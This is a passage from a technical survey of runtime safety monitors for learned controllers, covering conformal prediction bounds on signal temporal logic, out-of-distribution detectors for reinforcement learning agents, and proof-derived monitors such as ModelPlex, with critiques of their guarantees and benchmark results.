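The 95% is an average over runs like the calibration runs, not the probability that the bound holds in the current run. The bound can hold much less often in some situations. For example, if 90% of runs are easy and the bound holds in 99% of them, it could hold in only 10% of the difficult runs and still hold in 90% of runs overall.

It is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and its true coverage will typically be within about two percentage points of 95% with 99 runs, or 0.7 points with 999. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge this and reuse one calibration set for all their tests, which is reasonable if the set is large.

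Their theorem is that a run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ if its predicted robustness value is greater than C. For δ = 0.05, the proof shows that at most 5% of all runs both pass without an alarm and end in a violation. This is weaker than a guarantee that 95% of the runs without an alarm are safe, and it means very little for a policy that rarely fails. SMARLA's highway agent crashed in 59 of 1,000 runs, so a monitor with δ = 0.05 could miss 50 of the 59 crashes and still meet its guarantee. Limiting the misses to a tenth of the crashes would require a δ of about 0.006, and therefore at least 169 calibration runs.

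If the engineer calibrates on unsafe runs alone, setting the alarm threshold to catch a large enough share of the recorded violations, the same rank argument limits the miss rate directly. Limiting it to 5% requires at least 19 unsafe runs, which may be hard to collect.

The guarantee holds only for a single check at a fixed time t. A monitor that makes ten checks per run, each with δ = 0.05, could be wrong at least once in up to half of all runs. Using δ = 0.005 for each check would keep that share to at most 5%.

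### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated F-16 during a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. They monitored whether the altitude would stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. The predictor was an LSTM that took only past altitudes as input. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs.

The second test used two lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a long left turn. After the first ten seconds, the car had to stay within 2.25 units of the lane's centre. With 200 calibration runs per controller, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each. One run of the first controller passed the check and then violated the property. No run of the second controller or the F-16 did this.

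These results confirm the coverage that the proof already implied. The paper doesn't report the number of violations or false alarms, and it never counts a run that triggers an alarm as a failure, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100 out of 100.

A second version of the method bounds the predicted state at every future step, then calculates the worst robustness value those bounds allow. Unlike the first version, it can identify which part of the formula is at risk of being violated. However, it must divide δ among all the steps. With 200 steps, each gets 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The F-16 experiment had enough, but the rank formula then selects the largest of the 5,680 errors at every step. The researchers did not try this version on the car because they had too few runs.

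### How the assumption breaks

The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the current run could have been any one of the calibration runs. A worn bearing or a wet road breaks this assumption, because the predictor's errors may become larger than any in the calibration set while C stays the same.

Retraining the policy also invalidates the guarantee. The new policy visits different states and moves through them differently, even if it earns a higher average reward and crashes less often. The predictor and the calibration errors both come from runs of the old policy, so an engineer who replaces the policy has to collect new runs, at least for calibration.

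The monitor's own interventions are a less obvious problem. If a backup controller takes over after an alarm and later returns control, the policy continues from a state it might never have reached by itself. Interventions also bias the operating logs used for recalibration, which contain complete runs only where the monitor raised no alarm. The forecasts in those runs were optimistic, and the logs lack the dangerous runs that would show how wrong such forecasts can be. Recalibration therefore needs some runs in which alarms trigger no intervention, and these usually have to come from a simulator.

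### Allowing for a bounded shift

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, keep the guarantee when conditions change by a limited amount. They can measure the change in several ways, the simplest of which is the total variation distance ε. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If an error above C has a probability of at most δ − ε in the old conditions, its probability in the new ones is at most δ. For this distance, their formula therefore reduces to the original one with a stricter target:

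p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, a shift of 0.02 moves C from the 95th smallest error to the 97th. A shift of 0.04 moves it to the 99th, which is the largest. At 0.05 the bound is infinite no matter how many runs are collected, because a finite bound requires the permitted error rate δ to be greater than the shift.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of drones. It uses the same correction for the shift, but its logic can also describe the connections between drones, such as "this drone can always reach a low-flying drone within six seconds of communication time". The table shows the effect of the correction in both studies. The ranks follow from the formula above, with δ = 0.2 throughout.

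| Experiment | Estimated shift ε | Calibration runs | Rank without correction | Rank with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 with noisier altitude | 0.142 | 2,000 | 1,601 | 1,885 |
| Robot arm, box moved | 0.051 | 1,500 | 1,201 | 1,278 |
| One drone in a swarm of 5 | 0.172 | 500 | 401 | 487 |
| Swarm of 5, with communication | 0.140 | 500 | 401 | 471 |
| Swarm of 7, with communication | 0.077 | 500 | 401 | 440 |
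| Swarm of 10, with communication | 0.145 | 500 | 401 | 474 |

In the F-16 and drone experiments, the uncorrected bound fell short of the 80% target and the corrected one generally reached it, but the changes tested were tiny. The drones' reference speed went from 6 to 5.9, and this alone used up most of the permitted error rate. For the robot arm, the range of starting positions for the box moved by one centimetre in each direction. A change of season or a new warehouse would probably produce a shift well above 0.2, for which the method gives no finite bound.

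The engineer also has to know ε. For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing 800 runs from the old conditions with 800 from the new ones. An engineer with that many new runs could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the correction. The researchers estimated ε this way to check their method, and they suggest treating it as a tuning parameter in practice. This gives a safety margin of a known size, but the guarantee holds only if the chosen value is large enough.

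The 2023 paper also improved the version that bounds every future step. It divides each step's error by a typical error size for that step and keeps only the largest result from each run. This gives one score per run, so δ no longer has to be divided among the steps. This version was still very cautious with the drones. In one comparison, its bounds held in all 100 test runs, although the target was 70%.

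The same comparison shows why coverage is a poor way to judge a predictor. Zhao and colleagues tried three networks in the swarm of five. The transformer made the least accurate forecasts, yet its bound held in 87% of runs, compared with 78% for the LSTM and 69% for a convolutional network. C had grown to cover the transformer's large errors, so the lower bounds were little use for judging how safe a particular run was.

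Speed depends on the version. For the swarm of ten, the direct method took 47 seconds to calibrate and 0.09 seconds per test run, not counting the forecast itself. The version that bounds every state took 0.2 seconds to calibrate but almost 8 seconds per test run, which is too slow for most live monitors. A variant that bounds each condition in the formula took 0.19 seconds per test run.

### Several likely futures

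A car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on. If a right turn is illegal, a single interval for the robustness value must cover everything from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and doesn't show which choice is the problem. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate interval for each kind of future, which they call a mode.

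Their monitor, GenQPM, uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts these by mode. For each mode, the monitor takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the robustness values, then widens or narrows it using calibration runs from that mode. The calibration score for a run with actual robustness value ρ is

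max(lower end − ρ, ρ − upper end)

which is positive when ρ falls outside the range. The rank formula picks one of these scores, and the monitor extends the range by that amount at both ends. The result should contain the actual value in 90% of runs in each mode, so accurate forecasts for common modes can no longer hide poor forecasts for rare ones.

Cairoli and colleagues compared the total width of the intervals with the width of a single interval from the same generated trajectories. The coverage column shows the mode with the lowest coverage.

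| Problem | Single interval | Separate intervals | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% |
| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% |
| Junction, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% |
| Junction, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2% |

Separate intervals help most when the modes differ in safety. In the no-right-turn problem, the monitor always identified the right turn as the unsafe choice. When all three modes had similar, safe values, calibrating them separately only made the intervals wider. In the room with obstacles, the agent rarely took two of the four routes, so their intervals were infinite in some states, which appropriately reflects the lack of data. The paper says that every mode reached the desired coverage, but two of the five problems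 had a mode more than three percentage points below 90%.

When a new pedestrian or vehicle appears, the property changes and the old calibration no longer applies. Cairoli and colleagues' method then adds a generative model of the new pedestrian or vehicle, simulates its possible movements and recalibrates. The method also keeps tracking a pedestrian who disappears behind a tree. However, the new calibration scores come partly from simulated pedestrians, so they can't reveal an error in the pedestrian model.

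### One camera-based monitor for many rules

The methods so far use positions and speeds directly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a monitor that works from small overhead images and accepts new rules without retraining. It checks whether the recent past satisfied a rule, such as "there was enough clearance in front throughout the last 16 steps". Because it does not forecast, any advance warning has to come from a stricter rule.

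They compare two designs. The rolling monitor estimates seven current quantities from the images, including the clearance in each direction, and stores the estimates. To evaluate a rule about the last 16 steps, it takes the minimum or maximum of the stored values. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the robustness values of 70 simple statements, each of which applies "always" or "at some point" to one quantity over one of five periods. It evaluates longer rules by combining these statements with "and" and "or".

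One calibration can cover every such combination because taking a minimum or maximum preserves lower bounds. Suppose the estimates for two statements are 0.9 and 0.5, each with an error bound of 0.3. Their lower bounds are 0.6 and 0.2, so the lower bound for "both are true" is 0.2, the smaller of the two. Hoxha and colleagues also prove that, with the kind of decoder they use, no representation with less information can support all these rules.

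One test of the monitors used a simulated robot crossing among three pedestrians, with 1,000 calibration runs. Another used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 calibration runs. The target was 90% coverage at one randomly chosen moment in each run. For the rule about clearance in front, practically every moment was safe, so an ideal monitor would certify 100% of them.

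| Data and period | Error bound: semantic | Error bound: rolling | Certified safe: semantic | Certified safe: rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 1 step | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Simulation, 4 steps | 0.39 | 0.38 | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Simulation, 16 steps | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.81 | 0.91 | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Waymo, 4 steps | 0.82 | 1.64 | 96.9% | 91.0% |
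| Waymo, 16 steps | 1.91 | 2.94 | 85.5% | 74.4% |

The rolling monitor's bound grows with the period because it has to cover the worst error among all the stored estimates. The semantic-basis monitor has a harder learning problem, but its bound needs to cover only one error per statement. These bounds are specific to each rule, and the monitor recalculates them from stored calibration errors, without new images. A single bound for all the rules would be at least as large.

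A guarantee for every moment of a run requires a much larger error bound, because it uses the largest error in each calibration run. For the 16-step rule in the simulation, the semantic-basis bound rises from 0.56 to 5.61, and the monitor then certifies only 36.5% of moments. On the Waymo data, the rolling monitor does better under this stronger guarantee, certifying 65.5% of moments compared with 40.7%.

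The Waymo results also show that a monitor can meet its average coverage target and still certify many unsafe moments as safe. For one rule that the paper groups as safety-critical, 96% of moments were safe. The semantic-basis monitor met its 90% target, and 98.5% of its "safe" certificates were correct, but it certified 32% of the unsafe moments as safe. The rolling monitor certified 10% of the unsafe moments as safe, although it also certified fewer of the safe moments.

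### The controllers in these experiments

No experiment in these studies used a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Experiment | What controlled the system |
|---|---|
| F-16 | A conventional flight controller |
| Lane keeping | One network that imitated a driver, and one controller built on a safety function learned from expert demonstrations |
| Robot arm | The pick-and-place controller supplied with the simulator |
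| Drone swarm | A fixed flocking rule |
| Junction and room | A path planner that generated the trajectories |
| Robot among pedestrians | A controller with a built-in safety constraint |
| Waymo | Recorded traffic |

The proofs don't depend on how the controller works, so they also apply to a trained policy if its weights stay fixed and the calibration runs match its operating conditions. These experiments don't show how large C would be for such a policy. A policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value can switch from left to right after a very small change in the state, so two runs that look alike at time t may quickly diverge. If the predictor can't anticipate those switches, C will be large, and the monitor will meet its guarantee by raising an alarm in most safe runs.

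## Detecting conditions the policy was not trained for

When conditions change, a conformal bound can stop holding with no sign of this in the forecast. An out-of-distribution detector looks for the change itself. It learns what normal runs look like, usually from a few dozen recordings of the finished policy, then scores each new step by how much it differs from them and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

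The detector's main advantage is that, unlike SMARLA, it needs no data from unsafe runs. An unfamiliar input is a reasonable warning sign because a policy network outputs an action for every input, and the action doesn't show whether the input resembled anything in training.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. In the training conditions, it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs and never dropped the box dangerously (to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm). They then changed one condition at a time and ran the same policy 100 times after each change. With the box near the edge of the table, the arm succeeded in 89 runs and dropped the box dangerously in 12. With a box twice as large in each dimension, it succeeded in 14 and dropped the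 box dangerously in 52. A perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would raise an alarm in all 200 of these runs, including the 136 without a dangerous drop.

An agent can also commit a violation under familiar conditions. SMARLA's Cart-Pole agent left the track even though the simulator had not changed. A detector might catch some of these failures, because a policy can drift into states it rarely visited in training. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, call this state-based unfamiliarity, as opposed to a change in the environment. But if the policy learned the wrong action for a common state, the detector will find nothing unusual until the cart is close to leaving the track.

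### Disturbed observations and changed dynamics

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works, as when Cart-Pole's position sensor becomes noisy. A semantic anomaly changes how the environment responds to actions, as when a bearing wears out.

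Detectors that look at single observations tend to miss changed dynamics until the cart reaches an unusual state, while those that check whether each state follows from the last one can miss sensor faults. If the position sensor starts to read 0.5 units too far to the left, the readings jump once, but every later change looks normal because the cart moves the same way wherever it is on the track. The policy may then run the cart off the right-hand edge while the sensor reads 1.9.

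### Early detectors

SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), is an early detector for self-driving cars. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained on the driving network's training images, so it should rebuild familiar roads well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle uses the reconstruction error as its score, fits a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving, and sets its threshold from that distribution.

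To test SelfOracle, the researchers added rain, snow and a day-night cycle to a driving simulator and collected 765 labelled episodes in which the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate in normal conditions was 1%. The main criticism, made in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that SelfOracle's only connection to the driving network is their shared training images. It can therefore raise an alarm over an image that is hard to reconstruct even when the driving network can handle it easily.

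In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) detect unusual dynamics rather than unusual images. Their detector predicts the next few states from earlier ones and uses the prediction error as its anomaly score.

### PEDM

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) also takes the action into account. Haider, Roscher and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and most later detectors use it as the standard of comparison. Several networks learn from normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each one outputs a probability distribution, from which the detector draws several samples. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest sample:

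zₜ = min over all networks m and samples k of ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Suppose the samples for the cart's next velocity are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35. If the actual velocity is 0.34, the nearest sample is 0.35 and the score is 0.01² = 0.0001. If a worn bearing slows the cart to 0.20, the nearest sample is 0.30 and the score is 0.10² = 0.01, a hundred times higher. Taking the minimum over the samples keeps the score low when the environment is naturally random, because only one sample has to be close to the actual velocity.

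### DEXTER and DEEDEE

PEDM checks one step at a time, so it can miss a fault that makes each step only slightly odd. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes similar errors in frame after frame. DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues, looks for such patterns in four steps:

1. Take the last 10 values of one state variable, such as the cart's position.
2. Calculate several hundred standard time-series features, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values.
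3. Score the features with an isolation forest. Its trees split the normal data at random, and a point that takes few splits to separate from the rest gets a high anomaly score.
4. Repeat for every state variable and average the scores.

A variant called DEXTER+C adds up evidence over time. If Aₜ is the score at step t and Ā is its average in normal runs, the total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

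and the alarm comes when Sₜ passes a threshold. The threshold is meant to allow false alarms in 1% of normal runs. However, the published pseudocode leaves out the reset to zero when it calculates the threshold. If the differences Aₜ − Ā are −3, 1, 1 and 1, the total without resets never rises above 0, while the total with resets reaches 3. A program that followed the pseudocode would set the threshold too low and raise more false alarms than intended.

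Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the isolation forests but replace the hundreds of features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the last value is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σ (x_last − xᵢ)²

With s = 1.5, σ = 1 and a window shortened to four values, the sequence 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 has a mean of 1.15 and a similarity of 1.30. The sequence 1.0, 1.6, 0.7, 1.3 has the same mean but a similarity of 0.87, so the similarity feature distinguishes a smooth signal from a jagged one. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

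The table shows AUROC scores averaged over the published settings. The first two rows combine Cart-Pole and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Those tests included random noise from the start, and the fault made that noise correlated from one step to the next.

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
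| Reacher, minor change in dynamics | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Reacher, severe change in dynamics | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, PEDM is much better at detecting severe changes, but it isn't always quick. With the same method of adding up evidence, it detected severe changes to Cart-Pole's dynamics within 3 steps on average, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. In Reacher, PEDM took more than 190 steps for four of the five severe changes, close to the maximum of about 200, while DEXTER+C took 52 to 66 for the same four. For correlated observation noise in Cart-Pole, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps and PEDM took 79 to 199. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors, which seems sensible.

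Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why two features that ignore the order of events can detect correlated noise. One likely reason is that correlated errors cancel out less in a mean than independent errors do. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 10 independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.92 when successive errors have a correlation of 0.95. DEEDEE has a setting, σ, that needs tuning. If the tuning runs include faults, the detector loses the advantage of learning from normal runs alone.

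### Conformal tests on transitions

Prashant and colleagues add a statistical guarantee, based on the same ranking idea as conformal prediction. Five networks learn to reconstruct the next state from the current one, and do so accurately only for transitions common in training. The researchers sort the reconstruction errors from normal runs and use the error a fraction δ of the way up the list as the threshold. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors on a new transition are at or above the threshold.

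Prashant and colleagues claim that this method detects a share 1 − δ of out-of-distribution transitions, but the guarantee is of little use. With δ = 0.05, 95% of each network's errors on normal runs are above the threshold too. The detector uses five networks and raises an alarm only when all five agree, so it raises alarms on between 75% and 95% of normal steps. A program that raised alarms at random on 95% of steps would also detect 95% of faults. The claim further assumes that the networks reconstruct faulty transitions no better than normal ones, which calibration runs without faults can't confirm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. They require all five networks to agree to reduce these, but this also reduces detections.

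The ranking argument guarantees that, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, at most about 5% of normal steps trigger an alarm, but it does not limit the miss rate.

The detector works fairly well. Its AUROC for detecting changed environments ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 on four problems, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these scores don't show whether the guarantee holds.

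### OOD-RL-Bench

The tests of DEXTER, DEEDEE and the conformal detector did not include stuck actuators or delayed readings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults, including these two. It used a single policy that lands a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard Gymnasium problem. The state consists of eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground), and the policy can fire one of three engines or none.

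The detectors learned from 30 normal runs. The researchers then recorded 20 runs with each fault. Each run lasted at most 500 steps, and the fault started at step 166. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm got the maximum delay of 334.

| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | The next state is far from every sampled prediction | 0.874 | 271.9 |
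| Time-series features | Recent states have unusual averages, spreads or trends | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | Few normal states are nearby | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several prediction networks disagree | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | The network rebuilds the state badly | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The state is far from the normal average, relative to the normal spread | 0.649 | 108.9 |
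| Lyapunov divergence | The run quickly moves away from similar normal runs | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Small deviations add up over time | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM has the best average but was the best detector for only four of the nine faults:

| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Every reading has a random error | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
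| Dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Some readings are in the wrong order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | Readings are several steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | The engines repeat an old command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
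| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow larger over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Four of the five observation faults are easy to detect. Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a state the spacecraft was in earlier. Action-dependent faults are hard because most steps may be normal. For both, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would make PEDM raise an alarm on about 85% of normal steps. Smaller faults are also harder to detect. PEDM scored 0.927 when the researchers made every movement 2.2 times as large, but only 0.608 at 1.15 times.

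Kernel density did best in the stuck-actuator test because the spacecraft soon ended up in unusual states. The method detected these consequences of the fault rather than the fault itself, since the log contains the policy's commands and not what the engines did.

Mittag and colleagues created the five observation faults by editing recordings of normal flights, so the policy never received the faulty readings. With a real delay, the policy would act on old observations and the spacecraft might start to wobble, which could make the fault easier to detect. The score of 0.697 for delayed observations therefore may not apply to a live system.

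### Matched-time scoring

A common way to test a detector is to compare its scores before and after a fault begins. This can be misleading, because scores often change during a run even when nothing is wrong. For example, a spacecraft's situation changes as it descends. If a detector's score rises during the descent even without a fault, the detector will seem to detect any fault that starts halfway down.

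OOD-RL-Bench tests the detectors on normal runs, labelling everything after step 166 as faulty. A good detector should score about 0.5, because the runs contain no faults. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812, and five other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

Matched-time scoring removes the effect. For every faulty run, the researchers record a second run with the same random seed and no fault, then compare the two runs' scores at step 300. The AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent ability to detect faults came from the drift in its scores. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. All the AUROCs in the two tables above use matched times.

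The comparison is still imperfect for faults that change the flight. One spacecraft may have landed by step 300 while the other is still in the air, and the difference in score then reflects the whole flight since the fault.

A live monitor has no fault-free twin to compare with, but it can compare each score with the usual score at that step. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a new detector called ACTI. If iₜ is the raw score, and μ(t) and σ(t) are its average and standard deviation at step t of normal runs, the corrected score is

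zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The detector averages this over the last 20 steps. The correction shortened the delay by 16 steps compared with using one average for the whole run. It should work best for tasks such as landing, where all runs follow a similar timetable, rather than for a robot that works all day without one.

### Why the best detector raised its alarms late

PEDM's delay of 271.9 steps comes from its threshold. OOD-RL-Bench sets the threshold to the highest score on any held-out normal transition, so one unusual moment, such as a hard touchdown, can set it for the whole flight. Faulty steps score higher than normal steps at the same point in the flight, which gives a good AUROC, but they rarely exceed the threshold. PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs with the action-dependent fault.

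In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and the average delay was 12.5 steps. The two delays aren't directly comparable because the second study used only four types of fault, including three of the easy ones. With the lower threshold, PEDM also raised false alarms on 4.9% of normal steps. If these were independent, practically every 500-step run would have at least one. A program that raised alarms at random at the same rate would have an average delay of about 20 steps.

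A short detection delay is evidence that a detector works only if its false-alarm rate per run is also low. In OOD-RL-Bench, CUSUM detected the action-dependent fault fastest, with an average delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC for that fault was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Its alarms therefore probably had little to do with the fault. For a latched alarm, an engineer should set the threshold from the highest score in each normal run. Thirty runs are too few to set a threshold this way for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

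### One environment and one policy

The rankings in OOD-RL-Bench come from one policy in one environment, with 20 runs per fault. Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the framework and not as a general comparison of detectors. The ACTI study tests how far such rankings carry over, with 15 detectors, six environments and ten separately trained policies in each. These are the matched-time AUROC scores for some of the detectors in four of the environments:

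| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot (swinging arm) | Ant (four-legged robot) | Breakout (simple video game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.982 | 0.909 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.961 | 0.805 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.951 | 0.838 |
| Time-series features | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.964 | 0.879 |
| Kernel density | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.652 | 0.693 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.916 | 0.797 |

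Time-series features beat PEDM in three of these environments but did far worse in Acrobot. Mahalanobis distance was worse than kernel density in LunarLander but much better in Ant. An engineer who chose a detector from the LunarLander results alone could easily choose badly for another system.

ACTI compares a network that predicts the next state with one that works backwards to the previous state. A simpler version without the backward network scored about the same and raised alarms 2 steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. ACTI takes about 2 microseconds per step, compared with 222 for PEDM and between 4,000 and 117,000 for DEXTER, which may be too slow for a fast control loop.

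The larger study provides less evidence about the hardest faults. The researchers compared detectors across all six environments only on faults whose severity they could control in every one. This excluded delayed observations and action-dependent dynamics, each of which failed that requirement in four environments. In LunarLander, ACTI scored about 0.68 on delayed observations, no better than PEDM had in the first study. All the environments are simulated, and every main comparison used faults that began suddenly.

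### Alarms in time to prevent harm

Haider and colleagues tested whether detecting a change gives enough warning to prevent an accident. To find the latest useful moment for an alarm, they replayed every robot-arm run that had a dangerous drop and stopped the arm earlier and earlier until the drop no longer happened. That moment was on average 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. They set the detectors' thresholds at the 99th percentile of normal scores.

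The table shows PEDM's results. The AUROC column shows how well PEDM distinguished changed conditions from normal ones. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Change | AUROC | Dangerous drops | Preventable | Alarm in time | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Ball instead of box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
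| Box near the edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

The paper reports that PEDM caught 65% of dangerous drops in time, averaged over the five changes. This somewhat understates the detector's performance, because the figure includes drops that stopping the arm could not have prevented. Of the 151 preventable drops, PEDM gave enough warning for 122, or 81%.

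The false alarms are a bigger problem. PEDM raised an alarm in 227 of the 302 harmless runs, or 75%. The conditions had changed in those runs, but stopping the arm would only have interrupted the task. With the moving box, PEDM raised an alarm in every harmless run, so the alarm could not be used to predict which runs would end in a drop.

The heavier box is the most worrying case because it looks normal and its weight doesn't affect the arm's movements until the gripper touches it. PEDM gave a warning in time for fewer than half of the drops. The arm still completed its task in 82 of the 100 runs, and at least 12 of those included a dangerous drop, so an operator who tracked only the success rate could also have missed the danger.

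## Checking proofs and certificates during operation

PEDM raised so many false alarms because it measures how unusual a step is, not how dangerous it is. A safety proof can separate the two because it rests on explicit conditions. As long as those conditions hold, the system is safe, however unusual its behaviour. A monitor can raise an alarm when one of them fails, because the proof then no longer applies.

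### Proving the permitted choices safe

Proving anything about a trained network over a whole run is hard, so Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, leave the network out of the proof. They model the system as a loop in which a controller picks any action that passes a test, and the physics then runs until the next control cycle. The statement to prove is

start condition → [(controller; physics)*] safe

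The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train at position x with speed v that must stop before point e. In each cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, it either brakes at rate b or accelerates at rate A. The model always permits braking. It permits acceleration only if

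x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b ≤ e

The terms vT + AT²/2 are the distance the train covers during the cycle, and the last term on the left is the distance it then needs to stop.

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, with A = 1, b = 2 and T = 1. It would cover 20.5 metres while accelerating to 21 metres per second, then need 21²/4 = 110.25 metres to stop, or 130.75 metres in all. With 140 metres left, it may accelerate. With 120 metres left, it must brake. It could still stop within 100 metres, but if it accelerated for one more second, it would overrun by about 11 metres. It has to brake for four cycles, down to 12 metres per second, before the test permits acceleration again.

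The proof uses an invariant, a condition that every cycle preserves. Here it is x + v²/2b ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time. The invariant holds at the start and implies x ≤ e. Braking preserves it because each metre travelled shortens the stopping distance by a metre. Acceleration preserves it because the test has already checked that the invariant will hold at the end of the cycle.

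The same test serves as the monitor during operation. A program puts the current position and speed into the inequality and rejects acceleration if the inequality does not hold. The proof does not depend on the policy, which may be a large network trained for speed, energy use and comfort. An engineer can therefore retrain the policy without redoing the proof, whereas a conformal bound would need new calibration runs.

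### Checking the response as well as the action

A permitted action is safe only if the train responds as the model predicts. ModelPlex therefore derives a second monitor, which compares successive measurements with the model. The derivation starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. A theorem prover reduces the loop to a single cycle, replaces the differential equations with their solution and eliminates the remaining "there exists". This leaves plain arithmetic. For the train, with acceleration a and elapsed time t, the new speed v⁺ and position x⁺ must satisfy

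v⁺ = v + at, x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2, 0 ≤ t ≤ T, v⁺ ≥ 0

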